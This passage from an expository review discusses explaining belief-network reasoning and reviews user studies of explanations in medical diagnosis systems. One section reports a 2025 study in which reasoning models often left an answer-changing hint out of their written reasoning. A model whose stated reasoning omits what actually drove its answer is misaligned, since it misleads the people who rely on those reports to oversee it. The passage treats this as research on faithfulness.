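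The loss from grouping may have been modest, since the strategy it replaced was not optimal either. To find the best plan for n unobserved features, a program would have to consider more than 2ⁿ plans, such as "look for the first feature, and if it is present, look for the second". Pathfinder therefore evaluated each feature as though the pathologist would make her diagnosis right after observing it. This shortcut can miss two features that are useful only in combination, but Heckerman and colleagues cite an earlier study of heart disease in which it did little harm to accuracy.

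Information is also not quite what a patient needs. Maximising it treats every disease as equally serious, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can kill the patient, while mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease only means that he takes antibiotics for a few weeks without needing them. Pathfinder later replaced the information measure with the value of information:

value = Σ P(f) × [U(best diagnosis after f) − U(best diagnosis before f)]

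Here U is the expected utility of a diagnosis, and both terms use the probabilities that apply after the result f. The program subtracts the cost of looking for each feature and recommends the feature with the highest remaining value, if that is above zero. Suppose that in the made-up case, a diagnosis has utility 1 if it gets the type of disease right and 0 if it does not. Then X has no value, because the pathologist still has an even chance of getting the type right. Y raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9, so it has a value of 0.4 and is the better question to ask as well as the easier one to explain.

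Heckerman and colleagues compared Pathfinder with a simplified version that used these utilities, so that a question's value depended only on what it revealed about whether the disease was benign or malignant. The two versions often recommended similar features, which suggests that organising questions around that one division would have lost little. But they describe the comparison as informal and give no numbers, and it does not cover the other groupings that a user could choose.

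*Bounded Conditioning* (2013), first presented in 1989, mentions that dividing problems into smaller ones through grouping also simplified calculating the value of information in Pathfinder.

With grouped questions, the explanation "this feature helps to tell malignant diseases from benign ones" is both easy to understand and faithful to the computation, because that is why the program chose the feature. But this solution suits questions better than conclusions. A program can ask a slightly worse question and still reach the right diagnosis, whereas changing how it combines the findings changes the diagnosis.

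The comparison in micromorts gives some idea of how much that might matter. It used 53 cases from a library of referrals to compare the version of Pathfinder that allows for dependence between features with an earlier one that assumed independence. The earlier version was in one respect easier to explain, because a program could list its fixed weights in a table like the one in GLADYS. Nathwani gave his own probabilities for each case, and the score was the expected harm of following the program's probabilities instead of his. The average was 340 micromorts for the earlier version and 16 for the later one. At $20 per micromort, the difference is worth about $6,000 to $6,500 per patient, which is a lot to give up for a simpler explanation. However, the scores varied enormously from case to case, and the difference did not quite reach significance at the usual 5 percent level.

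### Checking an account against the network

A builder who does not want to change the inference can still use a separate account, provided there is a way to keep it accurate. In a belief network, a program can test each sentence of the account against the network's probabilities and remove the false ones, whatever algorithm produced the conclusion. The resulting account will be true of the model, though it will not describe how the system computed the conclusion.

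This answers much of the objection to reconstruction, which was that the system might have reached its conclusion for reasons the account does not give. If the inference is exact, the evidence and the network's probabilities fully determine the answer. The program that passes messages and the program that adds up sixteen products therefore both arrive at 0.45, and a physician who wants to know why the probability is 0.45 does not need to know which of them she is using.

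The algorithm does matter when it only approximates the answer. The method in *Bounded Conditioning* splits an inference problem into parts and solves first the parts that it expects to affect the answer most, so that a program can stop early when time is short. A cruder program might add up only the two most probable combinations after the bark, ignore the other two, and give Harry a 0.41 probability of a cold. An explanation faithful to the network would account for 0.45, but not for the 0.04 difference, which comes from the approximation. The user then needs to know something about the computation, at least how large the error might be. The user also needs to know about the computation if the program has a bug.

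Checking each claim in the persuasive paragraph also does not catch the typing error. In the network with a prior of 0.8, sneezing does raise the probability of a cold, from 0.80 to 0.98. The dog could have made the paw marks, and Harry probably has a cold, with probability 0.97. Every claim passes because the fault is in what the paragraph leaves out.

A stricter check would help a little. Readers will take the paragraph to mean that Harry probably has a cold *because* he is sneezing, and a program can test that too, by removing the sneeze and checking whether a cold is still probable. Without the sneeze, the probability is 0.08 in the correct network but still 0.80 in the faulty one, so the faulty network's "because" is false. But the program has to recognise the claim before it can test it, and the paragraph only implies "because" by putting the sneeze first and the conclusion last.

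One could also check whether the stated reasons are enough to support the program's conclusion. Suppose a reader knows roughly how common colds are and accepts everything in the explanation. If he calculated correctly, he would arrive at a probability of 0.45. The program's figure is 0.97, so the explanation must have left out something important. NAG's second network, which represents the reader's beliefs, could support this test, but the result would depend on how accurately it represented them. If that network also gave a cold a prior of 0.8, the test would find nothing missing.

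Even an explanation that passes all these checks can mislead by what it emphasises. A balance sheet and INSITE can rank the same findings differently, and a short list of scenarios can leave out some that matter, even if everything they state is true. The network's probabilities don't determine which selection is right, because that depends on what the user is asking. For example, the paw marks and the bark explain what changed Harry's mind, while the sneeze and the prior explain why a cold is a possibility at all.

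This last difficulty also affects reports of the system's own computation. A full log avoids selection by including everything, but a user who cannot read all of it needs a summary, and whoever writes the summary has to choose what to include. Moore and Paris's Lisp adviser, which met their requirement of fidelity, mentioned only one of the many differences between SETQ and SETF in its knowledge base. A separate account that a program has checked against the network is therefore no worse in this respect than a readable report of the computation, and it is usually much easier to follow. Its disadvantage is that good general knowledge in the account can hide mistakes in the model. The simplest protection is to make the explainer take its content from the network alone and always show the prior. Harry would then lose the sentence about cat saliva, unless the program clearly marked it as background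 that did not affect the result.

### Language models that state their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The text reads like a trace, but the model computes its answer with billions of internal numbers, and the text may leave out whatever decided the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the stated reasoning left out the hint, much as the paragraph about Harry's cold left out the mistaken prior. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

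The researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the hint themselves and could compare the answers with and without it. INSITE does something similar when it removes a finding. This method works only for influences that someone thinks to test. With a belief network, a user who doubts a stated reason can also look up the probabilities behind it, and anyone who knows the subject can spot a 0.8 that should be 0.08. A language model has no such table of probabilities for what it says about colds and cats, so although its stated reasoning may be easier to read than anything BANTER or QIQ produced, a user cannot check it claim by claim against an explicit model.

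## Do explanations help the people who use the system?

A program can check whether an explanation is true of a belief network, but only a test with people can show whether it helps them. Few developers have run such a test, and most of the tests are small. Some researchers scored participants' answers, while others only asked participants whether they felt they understood.

### A test with single findings

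Elsaesser built his test around people's well-known tendency to ignore the prior when they learn how reliable a piece of evidence is. In his example, a drug test detects 90 percent of users, and many people conclude that an employee who tests positive is a user with probability 0.9. If 5 percent of employees use the drug and the test wrongly flags 10 percent of the others (made-up numbers), the correct probability is 0.32.

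He had a practical reason to care about this, since his program was meant for the US Environmental Protection Agency and a consultant had warned him that the agency's decision makers would "never use" a Bayesian system because they did not understand the probabilities. Toxicologists he interviewed there seemed to find his explanations understandable, but he considered such testimony the weakest kind of test.

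Elsaesser gave randomly chosen technical staff at MITRE seven problems taken or closely adapted from the psychological literature on how people ignore prior probabilities. For each problem, they picked one of five ranges for the probability in question. About 50 people saw only the problems. Another 50 or so saw the same problems with an explanation from his program inserted just before the question, and nothing drew their attention to it. Most people without the explanation chose the range that results from ignoring the prior. Those with the explanation chose the correct range noticeably more often. Elsaesser shows the results only as histograms and gives no figure for the size of the shift.

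Comparing two similar groups and scoring their answers was a good design. But Elsaesser's templates end with the posterior in words. The explanation about the employee would end with drug use described as "somewhat unlikely", and a participant could pick the right range just by trusting that phrase. Elsaesser needed a third group, shown the posterior without the reasons for it, to separate understanding from copying. Each problem also involved a single inference, so the test gives little evidence about findings that interact, like the paw marks and the bark.

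### INSITE and ten anaesthesia cases

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on people closer to its intended users. They combined it with ALARM, a network of 37 nodes that interprets monitor readings during surgery and calculates the probabilities of several emergencies. The participants were six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students who had completed at least one anaesthesia clerkship. Each participant judged ten written cases, which described the patient's history, the operation and nine monitor findings.

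For each case, the participant first wrote down the possible diagnoses, the reasons for them and what to do next. The participant then consulted ALARM and answered the same questions again. In half the cases, ALARM gave only its probabilities, and in the other half, the participant could also use INSITE to explain them. Suermondt and Cooper matched the participants by experience and the cases by difficulty, and randomised the order. This gave 130 case readings, 65 with explanations and 65 without. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged the diagnoses.

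| Result after consulting the computer | Readings without explanations | Readings with explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 | none |
| Confidence rose, in the anaesthetist's judgement | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| Participant rated the model too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
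| Participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

The explanations mainly prevented new mistakes and did little to remove wrong diagnoses that participants already had. Some participants added a wrong diagnosis after consulting ALARM, even though it ranked the correct one first in every case. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that users who understand a change in probability find it more credible, so they are less likely to include a disease that the evidence has made less probable.

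The result for confidence is less clear than it looks in the table. Participants also chose one of four next steps, ranging from continuing to monitor a normal patient to treating a problem they had identified. By this measure, confidence rose in 20 readings without explanations and 24 with them, which is not a significant difference. The larger difference comes from the anaesthetist's informal judgement of the actions that participants listed. Suermondt and Cooper do not say whether the anaesthetist knew which readings came with explanations.

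Participants were also more critical of ALARM when they saw explanations, although the network was the same. Suermondt and Cooper think the explanations showed participants how many possibilities the network left out. They call the difference in ratings statistically significant at p = 0.10, which is a lenient standard. If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Participants did not find the advice more helpful with explanations. They rated it better than "somewhat helpful" in 31 readings with explanations and 35 without.

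### Thirteen people and 130 readings

The p-values treat the 130 readings as independent, but they came from only 13 people. One participant who readily picks up new ideas from any list of diseases might account for several of the seven wrong additions. The design partly guards against this because everyone worked both with and without explanations, so a generally careless person would add errors to both columns of the table. But one or two people who react badly only to unexplained probabilities could still skew the comparison.

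The strength of the evidence depends on how many people made the readings. The share of wrong diagnoses grew in six readings, all without explanations. If six different people made them, all six did worse without explanations, and the probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 0.016. Suermondt and Cooper report that students made three of the readings and residents made the other three, so there were at least two people. If there were only two, the probability is 0.25. Their figures do not show whether the number was closer to two or six.

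The p-values for the diagnoses also match those from a one-sided test, which checks only for differences in favour of explanations. A two-sided test gives 0.06 instead of 0.03 for the new wrong diagnoses, and 0.03 instead of 0.01 for the growing share. The results are therefore encouraging but weak evidence that INSITE prevents mistakes. Suermondt and Cooper call the work a pilot study.

### What if the computer is wrong?

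The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Suermondt and Cooper did not want to mislead their participants, so they used only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly. Anyone who moved closer to ALARM's conclusion therefore moved closer to the correct diagnosis. The improvement would have been the same whether the explanations helped participants judge ALARM's conclusions or merely persuaded participants to accept them.

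Suppose that explanations raise the share of correct conclusions that users accept from 70 to 85 percent, but also raise the share of wrong conclusions they accept from 40 to 70 percent. The table shows how often users would respond correctly, by accepting a correct conclusion or rejecting a wrong one:

| Share of the system's conclusions that are correct | Correct responses without explanations | Correct responses with explanations |
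|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 60% | 66% | 63% |

With these made-up numbers, explanations do harm once the system is right less than two thirds of the time. Even when it is right 80 percent of the time, explanations would lead users to accept 14 wrong conclusions in every 100 cases instead of 8. The INSITE study corresponds to the top row, where this harm cannot appear.

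Suermondt and Cooper left open whether INSITE would give users false confidence in a wrong conclusion or help them reject it. The harsher ratings of ALARM's model suggest that it might help, but that difference had a p-value of 0.10. Suermondt and Cooper also wondered whether physicians in a real clinic would ask for explanations at all, especially since INSITE needs extra time to produce them, or would take the computer's conclusions for granted.

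### Explanations for trauma doctors

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, adapted INSITE's omission test for doctors who have little time. Their program omits only one finding at a time, needs no settings from the user, and also handles continuous variables such as blood pressure. It measures the effect of an omission by the Hellinger distance between the probabilities pᵢ with all the findings and the probabilities qᵢ without one of them:

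D = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

This distance runs from 0 to 1. Unlike cross-entropy, it is always defined, even if one of the probabilities is zero. The program starts with a high threshold for what counts as important and lowers it until at least half of the findings qualify.

The explanation has three levels of detail. The first lists the important findings for and against the conclusion. The second gives the new probabilities of unobserved variables close to the conclusion (its parents, children and children's other parents) in the network. The third and most detailed level shows how each important finding affected those variables.

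For Harry's cold, the distances are 0.31 for the sneeze, 0.13 for the bark and 0.05 for the paw marks. With the thresholds from Kyrimi and colleagues' own example, the program would list only the sneeze and the bark, because two findings out of three are enough. It would also report that an allergy now has a probability of 0.60, and that the sneeze supports an allergy while the bark counts against it. This describes the network accurately but leaves out the paw marks and the cat, so Harry still cannot tell what a bark has to do with an allergy. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that omitting findings one at a time can miss interactions, and that the intermediate level can miss important variables further from the conclusion.

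They tested the program with a network that estimates a trauma patient's risk of coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly, within ten minutes of arrival at hospital. In one sample case, the risk is 11 percent, which the program describes as a 14 percent increase over the average trauma patient. This is a rise of little more than one percentage point. According to the intermediate level, the rise is small because the supply of oxygen to the patient's tissues is probably normal, although the injuries are much more likely than average to be severe.

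The study used nearly the same design as the INSITE study. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten cases before and after seeing the network's prediction, and in half of the cases they also saw an explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues again selected only cases that the network had classified correctly.

They found no evidence that explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the prediction (p = 0.82). The clinicians also did not find an explained prediction more useful for confirming their assessment (p = 0.36) or revising it (p = 0.81). None of the computer's information changed what the clinicians planned to do next.

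One comparison did favour the explanations. When the patient had coagulopathy, clinicians rated the risk higher if they had seen an explanation (p = 0.048). But this was one of five comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions. If explanations made no difference, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time.

Kyrimi and colleagues tested whether explanations lowered clinicians' ratings for patients without coagulopathy. The p-value was 0.98, but they do not say whether the test was one-sided. If it was two-sided, there was almost no difference. If it was one-sided, the ratings tended to go up for these patients too, which would mean the explanations made clinicians more worried about all patients. One clinician commented that the weighting leaned towards a higher chance of coagulopathy.

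Kyrimi and colleagues also compared the explanations with the clinicians' own reasoning. Before seeing the prediction, each clinician listed the most important findings. In 71 percent of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had listed. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the program includes at least half of all the findings by design, and Kyrimi and colleagues did not count extra findings against it. A program that tossed a coin to decide whether to include each finding would include at least half of a four-finding list 69 percent of the time, and at least half of a three-finding list 50 percent of the time.

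The clinicians rated about 65 percent of the explanations as clear. They liked the short list of findings but thought the most detailed level was too wordy, and one suggested colour coding for use "in the heat of battle". Kyrimi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the explanations had so little effect. The clinicians were very experienced, most cases matched their expectations, and trauma patients receive much the same initial care whether or not they have coagulopathy. An explanation is unlikely to change a decision that the prediction would not change. INSITE's participants were students and residents working on cases chosen to be difficult, so the two studies are compatible with the idea that explanations mostly help less experienced people with harder problems, though neither tested it directly.

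### Asking people whether they understand

Other researchers have asked people for their impressions of explanations. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, asked which explanations users can understand. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) reports a survey in which participants judged how well they understood four kinds of explanation. It notes that researchers had done a lot of technical work on such methods but knew little about what using them was like. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, looked at explanations that describe how a conclusion would change if the facts were different.

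The small test in which users preferred factor arguments to other explanations also relied on people's opinions. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports that the alternatives included Kyrimi and colleagues' method and that the 25 participants had backgrounds in computer science and engineering. They may have found a step-by-step account of probabilities easier to read than most doctors would.

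Babakov and colleagues tested whether factor arguments also work for the general public. They recruited 124 people online and gave them a short introduction to belief networks and a five-question quiz. Each participant then saw one scenario from a network about car insurance. In one of the scenarios, a car has anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment costs about $10,000. These facts raise the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants rated the prediction, then read two factor arguments for it and rated the explanation.

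Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations "significantly improved" understanding and trust, but their design cannot support this. They asked participants to rate different statements before and after the explanation, so they could not measure a change. They also had no comparison group and report no significance test. Participants who agreed that the explanation helped them understand may still have misunderstood it, and they were not tested on this. Babakov and colleagues themselves cite research by Zana Buçinca and others which found that subjective measures can mislead in studies of this kind.

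Babakov and colleagues' results also come from a selected 88 of their 124 participants. They excluded 25 people for scoring below four on the quiz and others for rushing or giving worthless answers. The scenarios involved reasoning about how one cause affects belief in another, but the introduction did not cover this because they thought it might be too difficult for the public.

The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. Many wanted to know how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. Some noticed that the text and the picture seemed to disagree. In the text, one line of reasoning "weakly" raised the probability of severe damage, while the picture showed it rising from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. The text described each line of reasoning separately and the picture showed their combined effect, but participants had no way to know this.

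Other participants asked where the initial probabilities came from and why they favored no damage. Asking the same about the faulty sneeze network would lead a user to the mistyped prior of 0.8. The participants could ask these questions because the prediction included the initial probabilities, which supports the advice to always show the prior.

None of these later studies seems to have examined what happens when an explanation supports a wrong conclusion. Suermondt and Cooper asked about false confidence more than thirty years ago, but apparently no one has published a test of it with a belief network. A researcher could test it fairly easily by adding some cases that the network gets wrong, or altering a few of its probabilities, and seeing whether participants with explanations notice the errors more often than participants without them.

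### Explanations for the people who build the network

Lacave and Díez concluded in 2002 that neither rule-based nor probabilistic expert systems had explanation methods that satisfied end users. Many methods for belief networks existed only in theory. Even the best working programs offered little more than a menu with a few options, and none could hold a dialogue. They also wrote that no method took account of what the user already knew, although they described NAG, which does this with its second network, as work in progress. They based their verdict on a checklist of desirable features, not on tests with users, but later tests give little reason to reverse it. In Kyrimi and colleagues' study, the experienced clinicians had shorter waiting times and no settings to adjust, and still found the full explanation too long.

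People who build belief networks have found explanations more useful. Several Spanish universities developed Elvira, a program for creating, running and explaining belief networks. It colours each arrow by its sign, positive or negative, as in a qualitative probabilistic network. It can also store several sets of findings, display their results side by side, and colour the nodes to show which probabilities have gone up or down.

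This makes some mistakes easy to spot. If the builder of the sneeze network swapped the two entries for barking, so that the dog barked only when it was absent, the arrow from dog to barking would change colour. A prior of 0.8 for a cold would show in the bars that Elvira draws for each node before the builder entered any findings, but not in the colours, because a prior does not belong to any arrow.

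The builders of HEPAR-II used the explanation facility Elvira for debugging. According to *Knowledge Acquisition in PROSTANET* (2003), it also helped the builders of Prostanet, a network for diagnosing prostate cancer, decide on the network's structure. In *Explanation of Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams in Elvira* (2007), Lacave, Luque and Díez describe how they used its explanations to build medical models. These accounts cover individual projects and come partly from Elvira's own developers, so they cannot show how many of the same mistakes the builders would have found without it.

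Still, explanations might work better for builders than for physicians, because builders have time to read them and can correct the network when they find a mistake. Builders also have a reason to examine explanations of correct conclusions. Lacave and Díez point out that a system may reach the right answer by a wrong argument, and that checking each step can reveal this before the argument produces a wrong answer in another case.
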